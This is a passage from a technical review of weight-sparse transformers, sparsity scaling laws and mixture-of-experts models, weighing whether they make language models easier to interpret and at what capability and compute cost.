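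Other circuits from the replication got the right answers by using a shortcut. One task was completing sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite gender. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Some nodes also changed roles after pruning, for example responding to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the circuit.

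These results weaken the evidence from circuit size more than they weaken the case for weight-sparse training itself. They also don't apply exactly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average value, which produces smaller and possibly less faithful circuits.

A wider model gives the pruning method more nodes to choose from. If some small circuits are accidental combinations of nodes, wider models should contain more of them, and part of the frontier's improvement with size could come from the pruning search rather than from the models. Repeating the frontier measurement with a stricter pruning method would show how large this part is.

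### Testing weights one at a time

Interpretability can also be tested without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote candidate rules for those places as small Python functions, such as "the current token is one of these numbers".

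To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule applied. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the loss caused by removing the weight, and putting the weight back only where the rule doesn't apply should recover no more than 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would recover all of the loss without explaining anything. The strictest version of the test requires the average score on ten further samples of text to pass reliably.

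| Model | Nonzero feedforward weights that passed the strictest test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model, about 1% nonzero | 15.0% ± 1.7 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories, about 2% nonzero | 9.6% ± 1.1 |
| Dense model with the same architecture and stories | 1.5% ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% ± 0.3 |

The two models trained on stories are the cleanest comparison. Weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to pass as weights in the dense one. This supports the claim that weight sparsity helps interpretability, and the evidence doesn't rely on pruned circuits. But the dense model still has a larger number of interpretable weights. For every 100 positions in the matrices, it has 1.5 weights that pass and 98.5 that don't, while the sparse model has about 0.2 that pass and 1.8 that don't. Sparsity therefore helps mostly by removing uninterpretable weights.

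Most of the remaining weights still failed the test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed. A weight may fail because it has several unrelated uses, or because its single use is too complicated for a short rule. The test also measures only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. With only one sparse model per dataset, the results can't show whether the share that passes rises or falls with model size.

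### Leaving part of the model dense

If making a whole model sparse reduces its capability, one option is to make only the parts that need to be interpretable sparse. The sparse model trained on stories comes from Drori (2026), which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe as joining a sparse core to a dense output head, the matrix that scores the possible next tokens. They write that this recovers more of the "loss-capability frontier" than fully sparse training. But they describe the models they tested only as a sparse one and a dense counterpart, so it isn't clear that the weights in the table come from the hybrid.

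The output head is a plausible place to allow dense weights, because there are usually more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. The hybrid combines a dense head with a sparse core, which lowers loss but allows superposition at the output. How this advantage changes with model size is unknown. With a fixed vocabulary, the head becomes a smaller share of the weights as the model grows, so making it dense might help large models less.

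Gao and colleagues tried a more radical way to avoid the cost, keeping the capable model dense and using a sparse one to explain it. They trained a sparse model alongside connecting layers, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They then changed a single node in the sparse model that recorded whether a string had begun with a single or a double quote, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of ending a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

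This approach takes no capability away from the dense model, but it requires training a sparse model good enough to imitate it. The experiments used four-layer models and simple tasks. Explaining everything a much larger dense model does would presumably require a sparse model nearly as capable, which brings back the compute problem. The team therefore suggests imitating a large model only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as cases of deception.

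### No measured trend in the gap to dense models

None of these results shows that the gap to dense models narrows as models grow. The main comparison with a dense model uses one pair of models, chosen to have about equal loss, so it measures the gain in interpretability at only one level of capability. The frontier contains only sparse models. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the compute is a range for the method as a whole, and Gao and colleagues don't say which end applies to larger models.

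Combining numbers from different parts of the paper wouldn't supply the missing data, because the team changed their settings during the project and warn that results from different plots are hard to compare. The Chinchilla constants can't convert their losses into equivalent model sizes either, since simple Python has a different irreducible loss from ordinary text and probably a different scaling exponent.

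Toy networks that avoid superposition drop rare features. A language model that did the same should be unusually bad at particular tokens. Gao's team compared a sparse and a dense model and found that their per-token losses had a correlation of 0.93, against 0.94 for two dense models that differed only in their random starting point. The sparse model therefore did badly on mostly the same tokens as the dense one. But this correlation depends mainly on common tokens, so it could hide a serious weakness on rare ones.

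Another result suggests that the gap could widen with longer training. Training the sparse models on more data lowered their loss but generally enlarged their circuits, and the frontier between the two didn't improve. Larger models usually train on more data, and a sparse model that has to stay equally interpretable may benefit less from it than a dense model with no limit on circuit size.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to train dense and sparse models of several sizes on the same data and compare their losses at equal circuit size. Researchers studying weight sparsity as a way to save computation have measured the losses, but have not checked whether the models became easier to interpret.

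## How the loss gap between weight-sparse and dense models changes with size

Engineers set weights to zero so that models take less memory and compute, and they train sparse and dense models at many sizes to find out whether this is worthwhile. These experiments measure the loss gap but not superposition, which may have fallen very little. In a model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, a feedforward neuron reads about 512 of them when 75% of the weights are zero, which is enough to read features in superposition. It reads only a handful when 99.9% of the weights are zero, as in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

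### Sparsity as a constant multiplier

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted the first scaling law for weight sparsity in transformers trained on very large datasets. They trained 48 language models that fill in missing stretches of text, with 1.3 million to 85 million nonzero parameters and up to about 65 billion tokens. The share of zero weights was 0%, 50%, 75% or 87.5%. Each sparse run began with a dense model and removed the smallest weights between a quarter and three quarters of the way through training. The fitted law is

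loss = (16.8 × (1 − S)^0.722 + 45.0) / N^0.245 + (6.9 × 10⁸ / D)^0.203 + 0.651

where S is the share of weights that are zero, N the number of nonzero parameters and D the number of training tokens. Sparsity appears only in the first bracket, which is 61.8 for a dense model and smaller for a sparse one. A sparse model therefore performs like a dense model with a fixed multiple of its nonzero parameters:

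multiple = (61.8 / bracket)^(1/0.245)

This gives 1.59 at 50% sparsity, 2.16 at 75% and 2.63 at 87.5%. Dividing these by the ratio of total to nonzero parameters (2, 4 and 8) gives equivalent model sizes of 80%, 54% and 33%.

The formula has a constant multiple built in, so the evidence for constancy is how well the formula fits the data. When Frantar's team plotted loss against nonzero parameters on logarithmic scales, the lines for different sparsities were almost parallel. A separate fit to 112 image models gave multiples within 0.01 of those for text. The formula also came close to predicting the loss of a 2.3-billion-parameter model at 75% sparsity, which had almost seven times as many nonzero parameters as any model in the fit.

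A few individual losses in the paper's appendix allow a stricter check of whether the multiplier is constant. With the number of nonzero parameters fixed at 1.3 million, raising sparsity from 50% to 75% lowered the loss as much as adding 24% more parameters would have. At 42 million, the figure was 25%. Raising sparsity further to 87.5% was equivalent to adding another 17% in the small model but only 6% in the large one. These percentages depend on the law's own exponent, and the runs were the shortest in the study, perhaps too short for the larger model to benefit from so many extra positions. The results support a constant multiplier up to 75% sparsity but leave some doubt above that.

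Frantar and Alistarh found earlier that removing weights from a trained model, without retraining it, does less damage if the model is large, which seems to suggest that sparsity harms large models less. Frantar and colleagues think this probably reflects how robust large trained models are to disturbance. The experiment mainly compared each model with its own unpruned version, not with a smaller dense model.

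### The same sparsity at two sizes

This example uses two models at 75% sparsity, one with 23 million total parameters and one with 2.3 billion. The smaller model has 5.75 million nonzero parameters, so its size term is 51.2 / 5,750,000^0.245 = 1.130 nats. The size term for a dense model with 23 million parameters is 61.8 / 23,000,000^0.245 = 0.971 nats. If both train on the same number of tokens, the sparse model's loss is 0.158 nats higher.

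| Total parameters | Nonzero parameters | Loss above a dense model with the same total | Loss below a dense model with the same nonzero count | Equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 5.75 million | 0.158 nats | 0.235 nats | 46% smaller |
| 2.3 billion | 575 million | 0.051 nats | 0.076 nats | 46% smaller |

At constant sparsity, the loss gap between weight-sparse and dense models shrinks threefold as the models grow, but the capability penalty, measured in equivalent model size, stays the same. The sparse model's advantage over a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights shrinks at the same rate as the loss gap.

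### Newer laws for sparse training

The 2023 models were small, and few developers now use that type for large language models. Frantar, Evci and colleagues repeated the study with larger models that predict the next token in *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025). They again found a constant multiplier, about 10% more favourable to sparsity, and credited the improvement to better-tuned training.

They also assumed that the multiplier doesn't depend on the amount of training data. The check they describe used models with low-precision weights, not sparse ones. They also used a low-precision model to test whether training settings chosen for dense models suit compressed ones, and then used the dense settings throughout.

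*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) explains the multiplier by the model's average size during training. In its experiments, a model that started dense and gradually lost weights reached about the same loss as a dense model of that average size. A model that had lost 80% of its weights by the end averaged about 40% of its starting size, so it performed like a dense model of that size. This fraction depends on the pruning schedule and not on model size, so the penalty is again constant across model sizes.

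The fit by Jin's team covers three starting sizes, from 58 million to 468 million parameters. Its average error is 0.016 nats, rising to 0.03 at 60% sparsity. Under the Chinchilla constants, a loss difference of 0.03 nats is equivalent to changing the size of a 468-million-parameter model by almost 20%, so the fit could miss a modest trend in the penalty. The team also compared sparse and dense models with more than 1 billion parameters and found that they matched there too.

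In the largest of these studies, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained 500 models, keeping the sparse ones sparse from the first step. At intervals, they removed the smallest weights and switched on an equal number at random positions. For training without repeated data, their fitted law implies equivalent sizes similar to the earlier ones:

| Share of weights that are zero | Frantar and colleagues, 2023 | Frantar and colleagues, 2025 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
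|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 87% | 81% |
| 75% | 54% | 62% | 50% |
| 87.5% | 33% | not tested | 27% |

Each figure is the size of the dense model with equal loss, as a share of the sparse model's total parameters. The 2026 column is calculated here from the fitted constants.

Part of the difference between columns may come from tuning. Wu and colleagues found that sparse models needed a higher learning rate (the size of each training step), and that the best rate rose roughly in proportion to the ratio of total to nonzero parameters. Jin and colleagues, whose models start dense, found that the dense model's learning rate worked almost as well for sparse models as any other. When a sparse model needs different settings, using the dense model's settings exaggerates the capability cost.

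Wu's learning-rate tests also allow a direct comparison at 1.92 billion total parameters, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. In a table, the model with 75% zeros has a loss 0.01 nats lower than the dense model's. A loss given in the accompanying text would instead make it 0.04 nats higher, which is about what the fitted law predicts.

In all these laws, sparsity changes the constant in front of the size term but not the exponent. Liu and Gore expected this of most changes in architecture. The toy networks that avoided superposition had a lower exponent, so we would expect an unchanged exponent if moderately sparse language models still relied on superposition. This doesn't prove that they do, because the formulas assume a shared exponent and nobody looked for features in these models.

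### Training on the same data several times

Developers who run out of new text can train on the same tokens repeatedly, but with diminishing benefit. Wu and colleagues studied whether sparsity changes this. They trained models on 520 million, 1.3 billion or 2.6 billion unique tokens of web text, with up to 16 passes over the data. The models had 15 million to 960 million nonzero parameters and up to 1.92 billion parameters in total, and up to 93.75% of a model's parameters were zero. The researchers then tested their predictions on further models with up to 7.68 billion total parameters.

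In their law, U unique tokens repeated r times after the first pass are worth

U × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R)))

fresh tokens. Repetition can therefore add at most R times the original data. The fitted R is 4.4 for dense models and 6.9 at 50% sparsity, so however often a model repeats 1.3 billion tokens, they are worth at most 7 billion fresh ones to a dense model and about 10 billion to the half-sparse one. Wu and colleagues suggest that dense models tire of the data sooner because every step updates the same weights, but they offer no theory that would predict the numbers.

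Wu's team claims that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. They used the fitted law to find the lowest loss a dense model of any size could reach on a given dataset, with any number of passes, and then the sparsity that reached the same loss with the least computation. For 1.3 billion unique tokens, the best dense model has 2.6 billion parameters. A model with about 60% zeros and 0.68 billion nonzero parameters matches its loss with an eighth of the operations.

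The comparison favours sparsity because the dense model is near the point where more passes over the data and more parameters hardly help, so even a small improvement in loss would take a lot more computation. The larger examples are also far outside the range of the experiments. For 130 billion unique tokens, the law predicts that the best dense model has 320 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as the largest model tested. Refitting the law with each sparsity level left out in turn gave savings of 7 to 11 times, but this doesn't test whether the law holds at such sizes.

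The multiplier also stops being constant when data are repeated. The law similarly limits the benefit of making a model larger than its data warrant. By the fitted constants, the extra parameters can add the equivalent of at most about 11 times the data-optimal size in a dense model, but only about 3.6 times in a model with 93.75% zeros. Very sparse models would therefore gain less from growing once data run short, and their capability cost would rise with size even at constant sparsity. Wu and colleagues warn that the fit is least certain near the extremes of sparsity.

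### Operations counted and operations performed

Wu and colleagues calculated the savings in their study rather than measuring them on hardware. Their standard formula for computation counts only nonzero parameters. If the eightfold figure uses that formula, the saving would fall to about threefold on a chip that processes every zero, because the chip would do 2.5 times as much work at 60% sparsity. Wu and colleagues also analyse computation counting the zeros and still find moderate sparsity best, though they don't restate the eightfold figure for that case.

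Jin and colleagues likewise count only the remaining weights when they report that sparse and dense training reach equal loss for equal computation. Their program still multiplied by the zeros, because they lacked software and hardware that could skip weights at irregular positions. The actual computation is therefore 2.5 times the counted amount for a run that averages 40% of its starting size, and five times the counted amount during the final stretch at 80% sparsity.

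How much sparsity is worth using depends heavily on whether hardware can skip zeros during training. Frantar and colleagues calculated in 2023 how long training must be before a text model with 50% zeros beats a dense one with the same number of nonzero parameters and the same training budget. The threshold is less than three times the training that is optimal for a dense model if hardware skips zeros as soon as they appear, and about 70 times if it never skips them during training. Even perfect skipping wouldn't speed up the whole model, because some operations, such as normalization, don't use sparse weights.

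Some chips, including recent Nvidia processors, can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, such as two nonzero weights in every group of four. In the 2023 experiments, this two-in-four pattern performed about as well as irregular 50% sparsity. Allowing only one nonzero weight in four brought little further benefit. A model with that pattern performed like a dense model with 1.62 times its nonzero parameters, compared with 2.16 times for irregular 75% sparsity.

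In the 2025 study, the two-in-four pattern had a loss 0.05 nats higher than irregular sparsity in a model of 100 million parameters. The extra loss disappeared with a pattern of 64 nonzero weights in every 128. Patterns that leave more freedom in where to put the nonzero weights therefore lose less capability, but that freedom also makes the zeros hard for hardware to skip.

### From 75% to 99.9% zeros

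An eightfold saving is compatible with the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty of interpretable sparse models because the two figures refer to very different models. Most of the difference comes from how many weights are zero and whether the count includes them. The table extends the 2023 law to the sparsity that Gao and colleagues used, assuming that the hardware processes every zero and that the models are trained on the same number of tokens.

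| Share of weights that are zero | Size of the equivalent dense model, as a multiple of nonzero parameters | Computation relative to that dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.16 | 1.9 times |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3 times |
| 99% | 3.46 | 29 times |
| 99.9% | 3.61 | 280 times |

The two lower rows extrapolate far beyond the fitted range and apply a law fitted to image and text models to Python code. Still, a penalty in the hundreds is about what the law predicts for 99.9% zeros, without any added penalty for interpretability. The true penalty may be higher, because Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results than the law predicts when only 1 weight in 64 was nonzero.

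Gao and colleagues also made choices that efficiency researchers would avoid, such as limiting activations as well as weights. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) reports that the effects of separate forms of compression usually multiply, so limiting activations would reduce the equivalent size by a further factor. The team also used very small attention heads, which seemed easier to interpret but run less efficiently. Many neurons went dead during training, which wasted computation.

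The multiple in the table levels off at about 3.65, which limits how much Gao's models gain as their total parameter count grows. With 3.7 million nonzero parameters, the law predicts that a model with 7.4 million total parameters is equivalent to a dense model 80% of its size. If the total rises to 1.9 billion and the nonzero count stays the same, the equivalent size falls to 0.7% of the total. The model improves, but far less than a dense model of the same total size would. The penalty is constant only if the share of nonzero weights stays the same, and Gao's team reported no circuit sizes for that case.

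In the earlier example, the share of weights that are nonzero falls as the model grows from 14.8 million nonzero weights out of 1.9 billion to 1 billion out of 8.7 trillion, with depth and the number of nonzero weights per neuron held constant. By the same extrapolation, on hardware that processes every zero, the sparse model would need 37 times as much computation as an equally capable dense model at the smaller size and about 2,400 times as much at the larger. On hardware that skipped every zero without any overhead, it would need less than a third of the dense model's computation at either size.

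## Mixtures of experts: more parameters, few of them active

Hardware can easily skip a whole block of a matrix, but not zeros scattered through it. A mixture of experts therefore divides each feedforward layer into blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Developers adopted the design to save computation, not to make models easier to interpret. It is now the usual choice for leading models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) found it in all ten of the top-ranked models whose architecture was public. If it also reduced superposition, the largest models might already be getting easier to interpret without becoming less capable.

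### How a router chooses experts

For each token, a small matrix called the router turns the residual stream into one score per expert. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Here x is the layer's input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight based on that expert's score. The weight is zero for every expert the router doesn't choose.

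*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compares two open models, the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense model OLMo-1B. Both have 16 layers. Each OLMoE layer has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons, or 65,536 neurons in total, but runs only eight experts, or 8,192 neurons, per token. Each OLMo-1B layer has 8,192 neurons and runs all of them. OLMoE therefore stores eight times as many neurons as OLMo-1B but computes the same number per token.

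A dense layer computes every neuron for every token, so a neuron dedicated to a rare feature wastes nearly all the computation spent on it. Superposition avoids this waste by having one neuron serve several rare features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) explains how routing avoids it differently. It credits Elhage and colleagues' paper on toy models with the central point, that dedicated neurons become the best choice when a model spends computation only on the features that are present. For example, if one neuron serves both patent law and LaTeX formulas, a mixture can instead give each feature its own neuron, in different experts, and run only the one it needs, so the extra neuron takes up memory but adds no computation.

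The router still chooses whole experts rather than single neurons. When OLMoE runs an expert, it computes all 1,024 of that expert's neurons, so there is still an advantage to having rare features share neurons within the expert. This advantage shrinks as experts get smaller, with one neuron per expert as the limiting case.

Chaudhari's team also describe a toy mixture that avoids superposition by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and at most five present at once, that takes about 75 million experts. The construction proves that such a mixture can exist, but it isn't a practical design.

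### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

To see what training does, Chaudhari and colleagues turned the toy network from the octahedron example into a mixture. Each expert is a small copy of that network with its own dimensions. The task is to compress 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions and then rebuild them. Four networks divide the 20 dimensions differently:

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Dimensions in use |
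|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 in one block | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

They measure superposition as the number of features per dimension:

features per dimension = (1/k) × Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

As in the earlier toy networks, the direction of a represented feature has a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared lengths, ‖Wᵉ‖², is roughly the number of features in expert e. Dividing by m, the expert's number of dimensions, gives its features per dimension. The factor pₑ weights each expert by how much the router uses it. The resulting value was highest for the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose.

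This trend is somewhat doubtful because Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability of using an expert, which adds up to k across experts, and as the expert's average routing weight, which adds up to 1. If they calculated with routing weights, dividing by k would make the result half as large as it should be for the network with ten experts, and a fifth as large for the one with twenty. That error would produce a falling trend by itself. The experts also get narrower as their number rises, and a one-dimensional expert has no room for the nearly perpendicular directions that let superposed features coexist with little interference.

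The paper's abstract attributes the improvement to a smaller share of active experts, but this share stays between 20% and 25% in the comparison above. Evidence for the claim comes from even smaller networks, with two or three features and one active expert. When those networks had more experts, their features overlapped less, but each new expert also added dimensions. In one case, three experts with two dimensions each provided six dimensions for three features, which left little need for superposition.

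With equal total parameters, the dense network reconstructed the features more accurately than the mixture of experts, no matter how rare the features were. The difference in loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 and shrank as the number of experts grew. In this toy setting, the mixture therefore has a capability cost at equal total parameters, although it uses only about a quarter of its dimensions on each input.

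### Single neurons in twelve language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models, using Gurnee and colleagues' method of training classifiers on a few neurons at a time. They tested six mixtures and six dense models:

| Mixtures of experts | Share of experts active | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | OLMo-1B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | OLMo-7B |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | Llama-3.2-3B |
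| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9% | Qwen3-4B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | Ministral-3-3B |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | Pythia-12b |

The 58 features they tested include parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and computer code, and simple text properties such as capital letters. For each feature, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the feature and half without. They trained classifiers on 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixtures, then kept the best result. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected and has a maximum of 1.

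When the classifiers used a single neuron, the mixtures often scored close to perfect, while dense models with similar numbers of active parameters did much worse. The difference shrank as the classifiers used more neurons. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, which has about as many total parameters but seven times as many active ones. This comparison suggests that total size alone doesn't explain the advantage. Among the mixtures, Mixtral scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst's team conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as the active share falls.

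However, the method has more chances to find a good neuron in a mixture. It searches 1,024 experts in OLMoE, with about 1 million neurons in total, but only 32 layers in OLMo-7B, with about 350,000. The same bias could produce the trend with active share, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Mixtral has only 256. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate data for choosing the best expert, so some of the chosen experts may have scored well by chance.

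Routing also changes the test. For each expert, Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router had sent there, which could leave far more examples with the feature than without it. The paper doesn't mention rebalancing them. A classifier that always predicts the feature gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data but 0.97 if 95% of the tokens have the feature, so a high score may come more from the router's sorting than from the neuron. That sorting is still useful for interpreting the model. The samples are also small, since an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens.

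In image models, too, having more experts is linked to greater specialization. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) removes one expert at a time from an image classifier and records which classes become harder to recognize. When the model had more experts in total, removing one affected fewer classes. However, recognizing a limited set of image classes is a much narrower task than predicting text.

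### Whether whole experts have one meaning

An expert full of monosemantic neurons can still do many unrelated things, because it has hundreds or thousands of neurons. Ye and colleagues describe individual experts in language models as polysemantic. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) searched OLMoE for experts that specialized in one of 14 subjects, such as biology or law, and found none. An expert counted as specialized only if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for one subject as for any other.

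Herbst's team think the experts' specialties are narrower than subjects. One OLMoE expert, for example, mainly closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The team gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had its largest effect on the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. Another language model then used the description to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

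Like the ratings of SoLU neurons, these descriptions are limited because they cover only the passages where the expert has its strongest effects. Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word, which would rarely happen by chance. They also point out that the router didn't choose the expert on 80% of sentences written for other experts, but a random choice would leave it out 87.5% of the time, because OLMoE leaves 56 of its 64 experts inactive on every token.

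Ye and colleagues propose looking at the sequence of experts that a token passes through. In gpt-oss-20b, they recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Tokens that followed the same path usually had related meanings. For instance, "overseas" and two Chinese words for it followed the same path.

This doesn't give researchers the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers. Two tokens routed through the same nine experts probably have a lot in common, even if each of those experts has many meanings. Sorting tokens by path may therefore produce coherent groups without revealing what any expert computes.

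### What remains in the residual stream

Experts have separate neurons but share one residual stream. OLMoE's stream has 2,048 dimensions, and each layer's 65,536 neurons write to it. If every neuron had its own feature and the stream had to keep them all distinct, it would hold 32 features per dimension from that layer alone. Dedicated neurons can therefore increase the demand for superposition in the stream.

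Routing limits the interference, since only the active experts add to the residual stream for each token. But their outputs still overlap with one another and with what earlier layers have added. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some superposition probably remains and that features in different experts may overlap.

Ye's team measured which part of the stream controls the choice of expert. A router with N experts computes N scores, each a weighted sum of the stream's dimensions, so it can respond to at most N independent directions. For gpt-oss-20b, that is 32 out of 2,880. The team separated the router's directions from the rest of the stream, which can't affect the router's choice in that layer. Information about language, word identity and position was mostly in the rest of the stream, especially in middle layers. The router's directions predicted the current layer's top expert about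 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35%.

So the stream has to carry information past many routers that don't use it. If the stream's features are in superposition, some that are irrelevant to a router's choice will overlap with the directions it uses, and could affect that choice. Adding experts doesn't widen the stream. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the large penalty comes from removing superposition in the stream, which a mixture of experts doesn't do, so its good performance can't show that the penalty is small.

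### MoE-X and Monet

Ordinary experts use most of their neurons at once. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) try to change this with MoE-X. Its experts use ReLU, which leaves many neurons at exactly zero. Its router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate and gives priority to experts that would activate few.

The MoE-X experiments used eight-layer models trained on the written moves of chess games, where researchers can check neurons against the actual board position. The dense model had 4,096 neurons per layer. MoE-X and Switch, a standard mixture of experts, each had eight experts of 2,048 neurons and used two at a time, so they had as many active parameters as the dense model. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well researchers can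 recover the position from the neurons together.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, usual activation function | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X was the most interpretable by both measures. Its loss was also 0.002 lower than the dense model's, but that difference is too small to mean much without repeated runs. MoE-X also had four times as many stored neurons, and its training started from the weights of a trained dense model.

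Most of the improvement over Switch came from replacing the experts' usual activation function with ReLU, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. The special router added only another 0.011. In the dense model, though, ReLU slightly lowered both interpretability scores.

Monet, designed by Park and colleagues, has 262,144 experts in every layer. Each expert combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. This keeps the total number of parameters manageable, but 512 experts share each half. Yang's team suspect that this sharing explains why Monet scored below the ordinary dense model on their chess tests.

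Park and colleagues tested specialization by removing experts. When they removed the ones associated with Python from a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on code, its success rate on Python problems fell by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of about 1 point across the other five languages. The removed experts evidently mattered mainly for Python, but a group of experts can specialize in a language without each one having a single meaning.

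### A negative cost per active parameter

Park's team report results for OLMoE after training on 100 billion tokens, the same number they used for their own dense models. OLMoE has 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. On eight benchmarks, it averaged 50.2%, compared with 48.4% for a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters and 52.0% for one of 3.8 billion.

OLMoE performs about as well as a dense model with 2.2 billion parameters, based on interpolation between the dense models' scores. That is 1.7 times its active parameters and a third of its total. The estimate is rough because OLMoE's developers used a different training setup. Still, OLMoE does better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters and much worse than one with the same total.

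The two measures can also move in opposite directions as models grow. If a mixture performs like a dense model whose size is the square root of the mixture's active times total parameters, then a mixture with 1 in 8 parameters active matches a dense model 2.8 times its active size, or 35% of its total size. With 1 in 64 active, it matches one 8 times its active size, or 12.5% of its total size. If developers activate a smaller share of parameters in larger models, those mixtures will be further ahead of dense models with the same active size and further behind dense models with the same total size.

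*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) concludes that the advantage of mixtures over dense models widens as models and training budgets grow, provided developers also adjust the size of the experts. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that the advantage fades with size. The 2024 paper describes expert size by granularity, G, the number of smaller experts into which each original expert is split. Activating G times as many of these smaller experts keeps the number of active parameters the same but lets the router combine neurons more precisely.

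*Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024) draws the practical consequence from the relation

number of experts = G × total parameters / active parameters

Each OLMoE feedforward layer has 64 experts and each token uses eight of them, so there are eight times as many experts in total as are active. The paper argues that better performance requires more total parameters, more data and higher granularity. If computation per token stays fixed, this means using many small experts.

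Recent scaling laws treat active and total parameters separately. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) varies the two independently, for example with 30 million active out of 340 million. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a law in total parameters, sparsity and data separately for each of four expert sizes. Each fit was good, but the constants differed so much that no single set described all four sizes. A trend measured with large experts may therefore not hold for small ones. The 2026 paper also keeps the number of chosen experts fixed when it splits experts into smaller ones, which reduces the number of active parameters, so its results for smaller experts are not directly comparable with those of the 2024 law.

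Herbst and colleagues combine the capability trend with their own results to argue that scaling laws favour using more experts with a smaller active share, and that this also makes models more monosemantic. If both trends hold, larger models could become more interpretable while their advantage per unit of computation grows. But the extra capability may come simply from storing more parameters. Nobody has shown that reducing superposition across the whole network produces or preserves it.

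### Several sizes of the same design

Yang's team come closest to measuring how capability and interpretability change as one design gets larger and the share of active experts stays fixed. They trained small and medium language models with eight experts, two of them active, and dense models for comparison.

The mixtures had more active parameters than the dense models, 180 million against 124 million at the small size and 555 million against 354 million at the medium size. Each additional set of experts adds the same number of parameters, so the totals are about 520 million and 1.76 billion. The table uses the models' scores on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the Chinchilla constants to estimate the size of a dense model with the same loss.

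| Model | Loss below the dense model (nats) | Size of the equivalent dense model | As a multiple of active parameters | As a share of total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X, small | 0.16 | 260 million | 1.5 | 50% |
| MoE-X, medium | 0.15 | 1.0 billion | 1.8 | 57% |
| Switch, small | 0.22 | 360 million | 2.0 | 69% |
| Switch, medium | 0.11 | 720 million | 1.3 | 41% |

MoE-X seems to improve with size by both measures of equivalent size, while Switch seems to get worse. The two designs are similar, and there is only one model of each at each size, so noise or small differences in training could explain the disagreement. These results therefore don't establish a trend. But both designs gain capability per active parameter and lose it per total parameter.

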